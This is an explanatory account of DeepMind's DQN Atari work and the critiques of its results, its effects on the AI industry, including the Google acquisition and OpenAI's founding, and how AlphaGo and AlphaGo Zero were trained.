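Q-learning is guaranteed to find the right values if the program tries every action in every state repeatedly, keeps a table with a separate estimate for each one, and slowly reduces the learning rate. Such a table is useless for a video game, where the player almost never sees exactly the same few seconds of play twice. A network can generalise from one screen to similar ones, but Q-learning is then no longer guaranteed to find the right values.

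### How the estimates can diverge

A game with two states, A and B, and a single weight, w, is enough to show the problem. The player always goes from A to B, then the game ends, and it never gives a reward, so both states are worth 0. The estimated value is w for A and 2w for B, so the right value of w is 0.

Suppose w starts at 1. The target for A is 0.99 × 2 = 1.98, so the error is 0.98, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the weight rises to 1.098. This also raises the estimate for B, and therefore the target for A. Each further update on A multiplies the weight by 1.098, so it reaches about 11,500 after 100 updates.

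Updates on B would prevent this. B's target is 0, and since B's estimate changes twice as fast as w, one update on B reduces w by 40%. If the program trained on both states equally often, w would shrink to 0. The estimates diverge because the program trains on A far more often than on B, even though every game visits both.

This can happen with linear estimates too, if the program learns about one way of playing from data that another produced. Q-learning does this, because it estimates the value of playing as well as possible while the program still makes many random moves. A neural network adds further risks, because one update can change the estimates for thousands of other screens in ways that are hard to predict.

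### From screen to action

DeepMind's researchers reduced each frame to a greyscale image of 84 × 84 pixels. In the 2013 version, they shrank the frame to 110 × 84, then cropped it only because the GPU code they were reusing from AlexNet needed square images. The network received the last four of these processed frames stacked together, because a single frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is going.

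Convolutional layers with rectified units came next, then one fully connected layer, then an output layer with one unit for each possible action. Some earlier networks took the action as an extra input and had to run once for each action. DQN evaluated all the actions in one run, which saves a lot of time when a game has 18 of them.

| | 2013 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 16 filters, 8 × 8 | 32 filters, 8 × 8 |
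| Second | 32 filters, 4 × 4 | 64 filters, 4 × 4 |
| Third | none | 64 filters, 3 × 3 |
| Fully connected layer | 256 units | 512 units |
| Outputs | 4 to 18 | 4 to 18 |
| Weights, calculated from the layer sizes | about 680,000 | about 1.7 million |

Even the larger network had less than 3% as many weights as AlexNet. The difficulty was in training it on rewards.

At first the program chose all its actions at random. Over the first million frames, the share of random actions fell steadily to 10% and then stayed there. Otherwise it took the action with the highest estimate, so it could learn what other actions led to only from its random moves.

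The program chose an action on every fourth frame and repeated it in between, so it could play about four times as many games in the same time. In Space Invaders this made the lasers invisible, because they blink and were off in the frames the program saw. In 2013 the researchers used every third frame for that game instead. By 2015 they had a more general solution. They combined each frame with the one before it, keeping the brighter value of each pixel, and no longer needed the exception.

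A success may earn one point in one game and several hundred in another, which would make the errors, and so the weight changes, hundreds of times larger. During training the researchers therefore counted every gain as 1 and every loss as −1. This allowed them to use the same learning rate for every game, but the program could not learn to prefer a large reward to a small one.

### Experience replay

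Successive frames of a game are nearly identical. A program that trains on them in order may spend several seconds learning only about the left side of the screen. If its estimates then favour moving right, it spends the next few seconds learning only about the right side, and may undo what it learned about the left. As in the two-state example, training too much on some situations can make the estimates diverge.

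Experience replay breaks up these sequences. DQN stored each experience as a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state, and kept the most recent million frames in memory. For each update it drew 32 experiences at random, calculated their targets and adjusted the weights. One batch might include a ball near the bat, a lost ball from ten minutes earlier and a nearly cleared wall.

The memory also let the program use each experience several times. Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex rebuilt the 2015 version for *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017) and found that DeepMind's code made one update for every four actions. Each update used a batch of 32 experiences, so the program used each experience about eight times on average before it was deleted from the memory.

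Long-Ji Lin had combined replay with Q-learning and a small neural network by 1993. His programs took a short description of the situation as input rather than pictures. DQN's million stored frames take up about 7 gigabytes at one byte per pixel, which an ordinary desktop computer could hold in 2013 but not in 1993.

### The target network

Replay does not fix another weakness of Q-learning with a network. The network calculates its own targets, so an update can change the target as well as the estimate. In the Breakout example, the estimate was 2.5 and the target was 2.98. Suppose an update raises the estimate to 2.6. The next screen looks almost the same, so its estimate probably rises too, say from 2.0 to 2.1. The target then rises to 1 + 0.99 × 2.1 = 3.079, so the error barely falls, from 0.48 to 0.479.

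*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2015) dealt with this by using a second copy of the network only to calculate targets. The copy stays fixed while the main network trains, and the program replaces it with a new copy after a set number of updates. In the example, the target would stay at 2.98 and the error would fall to 0.38.

The 2015 version also limited the size of the error used in each update, so that one surprising experience could not change the weights drastically. It treated the loss of a life as the end of a game, so the target for a move that lost a life was just the immediate reward, with nothing added for future rewards. This strongly discouraged the program from losing lives.

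DeepMind's paper mentions this last change only briefly, but Roderick and colleagues found that it mattered a lot. In Seaquest, their program did clearly better throughout training when losing a life counted as the end of the game. In Breakout, it learned much faster at first with the change, but the version without it reached similar scores about halfway through training. The hint is reasonable, since any human player knows that losing a life is bad, but it gives the program information beyond the pixels and the score.

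### The results for seven games

In 2013 DeepMind trained DQN on 10 million frames for each of seven games. The researchers also played random moves and recorded the median score of an expert human player after about two hours on each game. The last column below compares DQN with the human on a scale that DeepMind introduced in 2015, where 0% is random play and 100% is the human score:

| Game | Random | Best earlier learner | DQN | Human | DQN on the human scale |
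|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 | 560% |
| Pong | −20.4 | −17 | 20 | −3 | 232% |
| Enduro | 0 | 159 | 470 | 368 | 128% |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 53% |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 | 11% |
| Q*bert | 157 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 110 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 6% |

The earlier learners in this table are the linear methods from Bellemare's group, and DQN beat them on every game without their hand-designed features. The improvement is especially clear in Pong. A game ends when one side reaches 21 points, so the scores in the table mean that the linear methods lost nearly every rally and DQN won nearly every one.

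The abstract claims the best result on only six games because HyperNEAT scored higher on Space Invaders. A version of HyperNEAT with a hand-written object detector scored 1,720 in its best single game, compared with 1,075 for DQN.

DQN's results against the human player were uneven. It scored far higher in Breakout, which immediately rewards fast and precise reactions. In Seaquest, where the player controls a submarine that must surface for air, it got only 6% of the way from random play to the human score. Mnih and colleagues said it did poorly in Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders because those games require strategies over long periods. They also described its Beam Rider performance as close to human, which overstates a result of 53% on the same scale.

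None of the seven training runs diverged. The average score jumped up and down during training, but the network's average estimate rose smoothly. This was good evidence that the method could be stable in practice, though the researchers had no proof that it always would be.

### The results for 49 games

For the 2015 paper, DeepMind tested DQN on the 49 games for which results from earlier methods were available. It beat the best earlier reinforcement learning method on 43 of them. On 29 games it scored more than 75% on the human scale, which the researchers counted as comparable to a human.

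The researchers trained a separate network for each of the 49 games, starting from random weights, and a network trained on Pong could not play Breakout. The network layout, learning procedure and settings were the same for every game. The researchers chose the settings through informal trials on five of the games and kept them for the other 44, so most of the results came from games not used for tuning.

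Each network trained on 50 million frames, or about 38 days of play. These figures agree only if the 50 million counts just the frames on which the program chose an action, which were one in every four. The console therefore produced about 200 million frames, which take about 38 days to play at 60 frames a second.

The human player was a professional games tester who practised each game for about two hours, then played it about 20 times for at most five minutes each time. DQN had more than 400 times as much practice. Neither had sound, and the tester could not pause or reload. The comparison shows that DQN could reach a good human score but learned far more slowly than a person. Two hours is little practice for someone who wants to be good at a game, and because of the five-minute limit, the scores don't show how long a strong player could keep going.

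DQN ran on a single desktop computer with a GPU and took about two weeks to train for each game, according to Choi in *Google AI Learns Classic Arcade Games From Scratch*. Many university groups could have trained it on a few games. Training it on all 49 would have taken almost two years on one such computer, so the full set was easier for a company with many machines.

Roderick and colleagues repeated the experiment on three games. This table also includes the 2013 scores, which come from a smaller network and less training:

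| Game | DQN 2013 | DQN 2015 | Roderick and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20 | 18.9 | 19.7 |
| Breakout | 168 | 401.2 | 339.3 |
| Seaquest | 1,705 | 5,286 | 6,309 |

Another group got results similar to DeepMind's, at least on the games compared. Its version used a slightly different rule for changing the weights and a lower learning rate, which the group thinks explains the differences. In Seaquest, DeepMind's 2015 program scored three times as high as its 2013 one, but still far below the human score in the 2013 paper.

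These scores also come from the best point in training. Roderick and colleagues saw a Breakout player average over 400, and then only about 200 after more training. Both they and DeepMind saved the weights that had done best in periodic tests and used those for the final scores.

Such drops can happen even while the estimates are improving. In an example from their paper, two actions are really worth 2 and 3. The network first estimates 0 and 1, so the program picks the better action. After more training the estimates are 2 and 1, and the program picks the worse action even though the total error is smaller. In Breakout, the direction of the ball makes almost no difference to the next few points, so the estimates for different actions are often very close and small errors can change the choice.

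### What the network learned

The network's value estimates closely followed the events of a game. In one stretch of Pong, all actions had a value of about 0.7 while the ball was far from the bat. As the ball came closer, the value of moving up stayed high and the value of moving down fell to −0.9, because moving down would have lost the point. In Space Invaders, a full screen of enemies and a nearly empty one both got high values, because clearing the last few enemies brings a new full screen to shoot at.

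In Breakout, DQN learned to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall and send the ball behind the wall, where it destroyed many bricks. A video published with the paper shows DQN at several stages of training, and the program uses the tunnel after 600 episodes. DQN's value estimate was about 17 while it was clearing the lowest bricks, about 21 just before it broke through, and above 23 afterwards.

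*From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015), DeepMind's summary of the work, calls strategies like tunnelling through the bricks in Breakout "surprisingly far-sighted". But the program scored for nearly every brick it removed, so it never had to give up immediate points for a later reward. Random play could also produce a partial tunnel. The strategy is impressive for a program that started without knowing what a ball was, but it is weak evidence of planning.

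### Tests with parts switched off

To find out which parts mattered, Mnih and colleagues trained four versions of DQN, with and without replay and with and without the separate target network. They tried three learning rates for each version, so that none would fail only because its learning rate suited a different design. Each run lasted 10 million frames, a fifth of the full training.

Removing either replay or the separate target network made the results worse. Kumaran and Hassabis report a "severe deterioration" without replay, and the *Nature* paper describes the system's success as critically dependent on it. The 2013 version worked without a separate target network, which also suggests that replay was the more important of the two.

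In another test on five games, the researchers kept replay and the target network but replaced the convolutional network with a single linear layer. This also lowered the scores, so the results did not come from the new training procedure alone.

The most important addition to Q-learning was therefore an idea from the early 1990s. Convolutional networks and Q-learning both dated from the 1980s, and Riedmiller had trained a network on a similar error in 2005. The GPU code from AlexNet and a shared test with dozens of games were much newer. Researchers had good reason to be careful, because the divergence results showed that training could fail. But nobody had shown that it would fail on a large network with a million varied experiences to learn from, and until about 2012 few people had the means to test this.

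### The games it could not play

DQN scored below the 75% level on 20 of the 49 games. It did worst in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player explores a maze of rooms, collecting keys and avoiding traps. It did nearly as badly in Private Eye and Gravitar.

Volodymyr Mnih told Choi that the program learned "essentially by pressing keys randomly" and then working out when this led to high scores. In Breakout, random play soon hits a brick, which gives the program a reward to learn from. If the first reward needs a long series of correct moves, random play may never reach it. With 18 actions to choose from, the chance of randomly choosing one particular series of ten is about one in 3.6 trillion. The odds are better in a real game because many different series would work, but replay and the target network don't help until the program gets its first reward.

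## What the Atari results changed in the field, and what critics found

DeepMind published its first Atari results in December 2013, and Google bought the company the next month. In 2015 Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI, partly to compete with Google. The number of papers on reinforcement learning also grew quickly in these years. The Atari results contributed to all of this, though probably less than the order of events suggests. Other researchers re-examined DQN's scores, and one group found that a much simpler learner could come close to them with the right features.

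### Why Google bought DeepMind

DeepMind had about 50 employees and no product at the time. MIT Technology Review's *Is Google Cornering the Market on Deep Learning?* (2014) gave the reported price for the company as more than $400 million. A week later, *For Google, a leg up in the artificial intelligence arms race* (Kopytoff, 2014) gave a range of $400 to $500 million, and a much later article in Mint gave $650 million. Currency may partly explain the difference, since British newspapers reported £400 million, then worth about $650 million.

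Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and ran DeepMind, has since said that its Atari-playing programs made the large technology companies take notice. According to Mint, which takes his remarks from the Times of India, he sold DeepMind partly because he thought keeping up with those companies would cost about $7 billion, and he was having trouble raising rounds of barely $10 million. Another reason was that larger companies were offering his researchers, who earned about $100,000, up to $10 million.

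The dates leave some doubt about how much the Atari paper mattered. By the same account, DeepMind's talks with Facebook had collapsed a year before the sale, so at least one large company was interested before the paper came out. (DeepMind may of course have shown it unpublished results.)

Yoshua Bengio told MIT Technology Review that he thought Google bought DeepMind mainly for its staff. He estimated that the world had only about 50 deep learning experts, many of them still graduate students, and that about a dozen worked at DeepMind. By that estimate, even the lowest reported price was more than $30 million per expert. A year earlier, Google had paid about $15 million per person for Hinton's three-person company. Facebook had started its own deep learning group in September 2013 and hired Yann LeCun to run it, so companies were already competing for these experts before DeepMind published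 its Atari results.

Hassabis and Bengio could both be right. A buyer cannot easily judge a research group that has no product, but executives could watch a program that had learned seven games. Kopytoff treated the Atari paper as a glimpse of the secretive company's progress. The paper probably made DeepMind more famous and raised its price, but Google had good reason to want a dozen such scarce specialists even without it.

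Hassabis and his co-founder Mustafa Suleyman spent three years after the sale trying to make DeepMind semi-independent, with a nine-member oversight board. They failed because Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, would not let artificial intelligence leave the core of the company. The lab, now called Google DeepMind, develops Google's Gemini models. In August 2026 Hassabis stopped running the lab and became its Chair, as well as Chief Scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Pichai and Hassabis announced the change in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Koray Kavukcuoglu, a co-author of both DQN papers, succeeded him. Pichai named DQN among the breakthroughs Kavukcuoglu had led.

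### The founding of OpenAI

On 25 May 2015, Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk to propose a "Manhattan Project for AI" at the firm. He thought nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. The project would recruit many of the top 50 or so researchers, and a nonprofit would ensure that the technology belonged to the world. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the message.

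Musk gave his own account in court in April 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. He testified that he had worried about AI for years and that Larry Page, one of Google's founders, did not take the danger seriously. Fortune (2026) reported his claim that OpenAI exists because Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital life. Gold, Delouya and Maruf (2026) reported in *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial* that he wanted an open-source nonprofit as a "counterpoint" to Google.

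This story suited Musk's case, since he was accusing OpenAI's leaders of abandoning a charitable mission. OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that Musk had pushed for a for-profit company and left when he could not control it. The jury rejected the lawsuit in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). But the claim that OpenAI began as an answer to Google does not depend on Musk's testimony, because Altman gave that reason in writing in 2015, long before the two men fell out.

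Some of the founders were worried about DeepMind in particular. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes two of them, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, writing that Musk feared Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means a system able to do most intellectual work as well as a person.) In another email, Altman wrote that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" to kill the new lab. Sutskever, one of AlexNet's three authors, left Google for OpenAI. Musk claimed that Page never spoke to him again after that, in testimony reported in The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned 'charity' mission*.

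None of these statements is about Atari, which was at most an indirect cause of OpenAI. The Atari results helped make DeepMind prominent, and buying DeepMind then made Google look more dangerous to people who were already worried about it. But Google was strong in machine learning without DeepMind. Before the purchase, Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, had estimated that the company employed between 5% and 50% of the world's leading experts in the field.

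### Reinforcement learning after DQN

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) plotted the number of reinforcement learning papers found on Google Scholar for each year, which rose steeply. They attributed the growing interest to promising results in Atari games, robot control, the board game Go and competitive video games.

Their count cannot separate the effect of DQN from other causes of growth. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, about a year after the *Nature* paper on Atari, and drew far more public attention. Machine learning as a whole was also growing. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) counted 1,206 papers at leading AI conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. One of the five conferences they followed did not take place in 2014, so the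 tenfold increase is a little too high. Still, if reinforcement learning had kept a constant share of these papers, the number of reinforcement learning papers would have risen about tenfold without any particular effect from DQN. A rise in that share during 2014 and 2015, before AlphaGo's match, would be better evidence of DQN's influence.

DQN's influence is easier to see in the work that built on it. *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (Hosu and Rebedea, 2016) lists several methods that kept DQN's basic design and changed one part of it. One spread training over many machines. Another, double Q-learning, corrected an error in the targets.

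Q-learning's targets use the highest estimate for the next state, and the highest of several uncertain estimates is usually too high. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is wrong by +1 or −1 with equal chance. The higher estimate is +1 in three cases out of four and −1 in the other, so it averages 0.5. Double Q-learning picks the action with one set of weights and takes its value from another. If the two sets make independent errors, the average is the correct value, 0. In the Atari version, the main network picks the action and the target network supplies the value. The target network is an older copy of the main one, so their errors are related, and the method only partly removes the overestimate.

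Prioritised replay changed how the program drew experiences from its memory. DQN was equally likely to draw any of them, including thousands it had nothing left to learn from. Prioritised replay favoured experiences with large prediction errors. In the simplest version, an experience with an error of 0.48 is drawn twelve times as often as one with an error of 0.04. Prioritised replay improved the scores on 41 of the 49 games.

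DQN also gave researchers a common baseline. By 2017, as Roderick and colleagues noted, researchers often compared new algorithms with DQN's published scores to show improvement. DeepMind had released its code, which contained details that the paper left out or barely mentioned. For example, the program played 50,000 random steps before it changed any weights. Roderick's group released its own version, which trained in about 3 days, compared with 10.5 days for the original on the same computer.

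The Arcade Learning Environment was older than DQN, but DQN gave many more people a reason to use it. In 2016, OpenAI released Gym, a package that let researchers run Atari games and simulated robots with the same commands. Hosu and Rebedea ranked Gym's launch beside AlphaGo among the field's biggest recent advances. Some of this sharing would have happened anyway, because sharing code became more common throughout AI research. Coakley and colleagues found that the proportion of experimental papers with open code rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024.

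### Simple features and a linear learner

Bellemare's group had tried linear methods on Atari before DQN and scored much lower. In 2015 Liang, Machado, Talvitie and Bowling tried linear methods again with better features. They studied the advantages of DQN's convolutional network and designed many simple yes-or-no features to provide the same advantages.

One measurement might be whether a yellow patch appears anywhere on the screen with a red patch just below it. If the ball is yellow and the bat is red, this detects a ball above the bat wherever the two are, much as a convolutional filter would. Other measurements compared patches in the current frame with those a few frames earlier, which captured movement. A linear learner using these measurements reached scores competitive with DQN's.

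This weakens the case that Atari needed deep learning. DeepMind had shown that DQN scored worse with a linear layer in place of its network, but that layer received the raw pixels. The 2015 features were a fairer test of what a linear method could do.

However, people had to design those features, and they did so after DQN had shown what was possible. The features also relied on Atari games drawing objects in a few flat colours. In a photograph, the colour of a ball changes with light and shadow, so a list of colour pairs would be much less useful. DQN's network learned its own features, and networks of the same general type were already the best method for photographs. The linear result is therefore a strong objection to using Atari scores as proof that deep networks are necessary, but a weaker objection to DQN as a general method.

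### Games that always repeat

In a 2017 review of the Arcade Learning Environment, Machado and colleagues discussed a program called the Brute that exploited the games' lack of randomness. It ignored the screen and searched for a sequence of moves that scored well.

DeepMind had taken some precautions against memorised sequences. In testing, it made 5% of moves random and began each game with a random number of idle frames, up to 30. The idle frames gave only 31 possible starting points, so the random moves were the better protection.

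Machado's group proposed a stronger test, now known as sticky actions. On every frame, the console has a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead of taking the new one. The chance that ten changes of action in a row all take effect on time is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%, so a fixed sequence soon goes wrong. The Brute's scores collapsed under this rule, while DQN's fell much less. Memorised sequences therefore do not explain DQN's results, though scores from before and after the change in rules are hard to compare.

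### How much results varied by chance

A network starts with random weights and a reinforcement learner makes random moves, so two training runs with the same settings can end differently. A number called the random seed determines both. Henderson and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged runner ten times, changing only the seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the groups' average learning curves were so far apart that a reader might have thought they came from two different methods.

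Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so one split does not show how often this would happen. But the experiment shows that an average over five runs can be misleading, and many papers at the time used fewer than five. Running more trials and reporting only the best ones was also fairly common.

Different code for the same method could matter even more. This table gives the runner's average score for three published versions of one method, with the same size of network:

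| Version of the code | Average score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,939 | 140 |
| 2016 | 834 | 317 |
| 2017 | 205 | 256 |

Settings also affected the results. In a test of another method on a simulated hopping robot, using a larger network cut the score from 2,790 to 61. Henderson and colleagues suspected that the larger network needed different values for its other settings.

They tested methods that adjust the choice of action directly, rather than DQN, and used simulated robots whose joints can move by any amount, whereas an Atari joystick has a few fixed positions. The same questions are still fair to ask of DQN, whose scores also jumped around during training.

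DQN's main result was probably not due to chance. Its lead over earlier learners in games such as Pong was too large, and Roderick's group got similar scores with its own version. DQN also used the same settings for all 49 games, which is harder to do with a method that is very sensitive to its settings.

The criticism applies more to the small improvements that followed, though testing on many games makes it easier to tell a real gain from chance. If prioritised replay had made no difference and each game were a coin toss, the chance of it doing better on 41 or more of 49 games would be about one in a million. A gain on only two or three tasks could much more easily be due to chance.

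### Montezuma's Revenge

In Montezuma's Revenge, the first reward is a key. To reach it, the player has to go down two ladders, cross the screen and a suspended platform, jump over a monster and climb another ladder. DQN almost never got that far by making random moves.

Hosu and Rebedea point out that people explore differently from DQN. A person who sees a ladder knows to try moving up or down, while DQN had to try all 18 actions. A player who does nothing in Breakout soon loses the ball, but in Montezuma's Revenge nothing happens, so a program can also fill its replay memory with useless experiences.

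To solve this, they saved 100 positions from a person's game and started each training game from one of them. Some were close enough to a reward for random moves to reach it. They also ended each game after 30 seconds to keep long stretches of standing still out of the memory. The trained program did much better than a random player. However, it also started from the saved positions in testing, so it never had to get through the opening alone.

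Later programs managed without a person's help. In 2018 Burda and colleagues at OpenAI gave a program a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens. One network with fixed random weights turned each screen into a list of numbers, and a second network learned to predict those numbers. The bonus grew with the prediction error, which was small for familiar screens and large for new ones. The program could earn these bonuses on its way to the key, long before it scored a point. It went on to beat the average human score.

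Go-Explore, from a group at Uber, saved the positions it reached, returned to promising ones and explored from there. It averaged more than 43,000 points, roughly ten times the score of DeepMind's human tester. The first version returned to saved positions by restoring them directly in the emulator, which an ordinary console doesn't allow, but a later version learned to reach them again by playing.

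In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 became the first program to beat the human tester on all 57 games in the larger set researchers were then using. Agent57 combined a bonus for new screens with several levels of exploration, and learned which level suited each game. DQN's failure at Montezuma's Revenge therefore came from its way of exploring, and a deep network that explored better solved the game.

### How much practice later programs needed

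The comparison with human learning did not look good for DQN, which had 38 days of play per game against two hours for the tester. Agent57 was far worse in this respect. Later programs reduced the amount of play enormously:

| Program | Play per game | Result against the human tester |
|---|---|---|
| DQN, 2015 | 38 days | At least about three-quarters as good on 29 of 49 games |
| Agent57, 2020 | Up to about 40 years | Better on all 57 games |
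| MEME, 2022 | About 75 days | Better on all 57 games |
| EfficientZero, 2021 | About 2 hours | Better on average over 26 games |

EfficientZero learned to predict the result of each move and used those predictions to look ahead before choosing one. It learned more from each minute of play by doing much more computation. Its result contradicts the claim that such programs always need far more play than a person, at least for these games. It did not beat the tester on every game, though, and its 26 test games left out most of those where rewards are hardest to find.

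A person also starts with years of experience of balls, ladders and doors, while DQN started with random weights. Two hours of play are therefore not equivalent for the two, and the comparison is a poor guide to which learns better from nothing. It is still useful to anybody who wants a robot to learn a task, because a robot cannot practise for 40 years.

On Atari, "better than human" usually means better than this one tester, whose scores were also far below those of the best human players. In 2019, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde compared programs with human world records and found that the leading programs were still far behind on most games.

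Programs can now beat the tester's scores without much difficulty, and recent work has moved towards learning from less play and under more realistic conditions. In 2025 Keen Technologies, founded by the programmer John Carmack, showed a learning program playing on a real Atari console. A camera filmed the screen and motors moved the joystick. The program had to cope with the delay between the camera filming the ball and the bat moving. The usual software has no such delay because it pauses the game until the program chooses an action.

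## AlphaGo and the forecasts about Go

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one in Seoul. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid to surround territory and capture each other's stones. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but before AlphaGo many people expected the same result in Go to take another decade. Like DQN, AlphaGo used deep networks and reinforcement learning, but it also searched through possible future moves.

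### Why the methods from chess failed

A chess program like Deep Blue looked at its possible moves, the replies to each, and so on as far as its computer allowed. It scored the positions it reached with a formula that people had written, and worked back to the best move. The number of possible sequences grows much faster in Go. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives about 35 legal moves per turn for chess and 250 for Go. Looking four turns ahead means about 1.5 million sequences in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. Games of Go also last longer, about 150 turns against 80.

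Scoring a position was an even bigger problem. In chess, a queen is worth far more than a pawn, so adding up the values of the pieces gives a fair idea of who is ahead. Go stones are all alike, and a stone's value depends on whether its group will survive, which may stay unclear for most of the game.

Go was hard for programs even on a small board. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) give about 10^38 possible positions for Go on a 9 × 9 board, fewer than the 10^45 for chess. But no program beat a world-class player on that board without a handicap until 2009, twelve years after Deep Blue's win.

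### Tree search with random games

Fuego, the program that won in 2009, used Monte Carlo tree search, which the computer scientist Rémi Coulom introduced in 2006. Fuego had no formula for scoring positions. In its basic form, the search plays random legal moves for both sides until the game ends, when it is easy to see who won, and repeats this many times. If these random games end in a win 73% of the time after one move and 54% after another, the first move is probably better.

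The program keeps the results in a tree of positions. In each round it follows promising moves down the tree, plays one random game from the position it reaches, and records the result for every position along the way. It then adds a new position to the tree. The program visits promising moves more often, so the tree grows deepest along the most likely lines of play.

Tree search also let Go programs benefit from faster computers. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* (computer-go.info) notes that extra processing power had little effect on them between about 2000 and 2006. After that it helped a lot, because many processors could share the search.

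Amateur ranks in Go run from high kyu numbers for beginners down to 1 kyu, and then from 1 dan upwards. A difference of one rank is worth about one handicap stone, which is roughly a free move at the start. In March 2013 Coulom's program, Crazy Stone, beat the five-time Japanese champion Yoshio Ishida with a handicap of four stones in its favour. Crazy Stone and a rival program, Zen, later reached 6 dan, a strong amateur level, on the online Go server KGS.

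### How DeepMind trained AlphaGo

DeepMind's researchers began with a convolutional network, called the policy network, that predicted human moves. They trained it for three weeks on 50 GPUs, using 160,000 games played on the KGS server by players of 6 to 9 dan. For each point on the board, the input included simple facts such as the colour of any stone there and how recently it had been played. The best version correctly predicted 57% of the moves in test positions, compared with 44.4% for the best network from any other group.

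DeepMind also trained a much simpler predictor on small patterns of stones. It was right only 24.2% of the time, but it chose a move in two millionths of a second, about 1,500 times faster than the policy network. AlphaGo used it to play games quickly to the end during its search.

Next, over a day, a copy of the policy network played about 1.28 million games against earlier versions of itself. Training made each of its moves a little more likely in the same position after a win, and a little less likely after a loss. Some bad moves in won games also became more likely, but over many games the good moves appeared more often in wins. The improved network won more than 80% of its games against the original. Without looking ahead, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, a free program that simulated 100,000 games before each move.

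The last network, the value network, predicted the winner from a position. When the researchers trained it on complete human games, it memorised them. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training positions but 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result, so each one adds little new information, much like the successive frames that caused trouble for DQN. The researchers therefore had the improved policy network play 30 million games against itself, and took only one position from each. The errors on training and new positions were then almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

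### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo's search followed the move with the highest value of this sum at each position in the tree:

Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

Q is the average result of the move so far, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. P is the probability that the policy network assigns to the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and c is a constant, which DeepMind set to 5. The second term favours moves with a high P that the search has rarely tried.

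Suppose the search has made 100 visits to the moves from a position:

| Move | P | N | Q | Second term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 70 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.30 | 25 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| C | 0.05 | 5 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.72 |

The search tries C next, although the network gave it only a 5% chance. AlphaGo evaluates each new position it reaches in two ways. Suppose the value network gives 0.4, but the fast predictor plays the game out and loses, which counts as −1. AlphaGo averages the two to get −0.3. This lowers the Q of move C from 0.30 to 0.20 and its sum to 0.56, so the search tries B next.

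When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits, which here is A, because a high average from five or six visits could easily be luck.

The original policy network, trained on human games, guided AlphaGo's search better than the self-taught one, even though the self-taught network was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues suggest that this was because people consider a wider range of promising moves, while the self-taught network concentrated on a single one.

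The researchers measured each part's contribution by removing it. Elo ratings put players on a scale where a lead of 230 points means winning about 79% of games:

| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo on one machine | 2,890 |
| Without the value network | 2,416 |
| Without the fast games | 2,177 |
| With a simpler predictor instead of the policy network | 2,077 |
| Policy network alone, no search | 1,517 |
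| Crazy Stone, for comparison | 1,929 |

The policy network made the biggest difference to AlphaGo's strength, and the value network and the fast simulated games were much better together than either was alone. AlphaGo also needed its search, because the policy network alone was about 400 Elo points weaker than Crazy Stone.

### The matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol

In October 2015 AlphaGo played Fan Hui, a professional and the European champion, in private and won all five formal games. Fan won two of the five informal games, which allowed much less time per move. AlphaGo ran on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs spread across many machines, but it evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

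Fan was a good test of whether AlphaGo could play at a professional level, but he was far from the top of the game, whereas Lee had won 18 international titles. For the match against Lee, AlphaGo used 48 TPUs, chips that Google had designed for neural networks. In the second game, AlphaGo's move 37 looked like a mistake to commentators, and Lee took about 15 minutes to answer it. AlphaGo won that game and took the match 4–1. In May 2017 a later version beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, 3–0.

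### What AlphaGo Zero removed

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games. Its input no longer included hand-chosen features, only the current and recent positions of the stones. One network replaced the separate policy and value networks, and the search no longer played games out to the end.

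AlphaGo Zero started by playing random moves and learned from its own search. Suppose the network gives a move a 10% chance, but the search then spends 40% of its visits on it. Training moves the network's probability towards 40% and its prediction of the winner towards the actual result. A better network improves the search, which provides better targets for the next round. The program still needed the rules of Go, which let it simulate any sequence of moves exactly, and this is possible for few tasks outside games.

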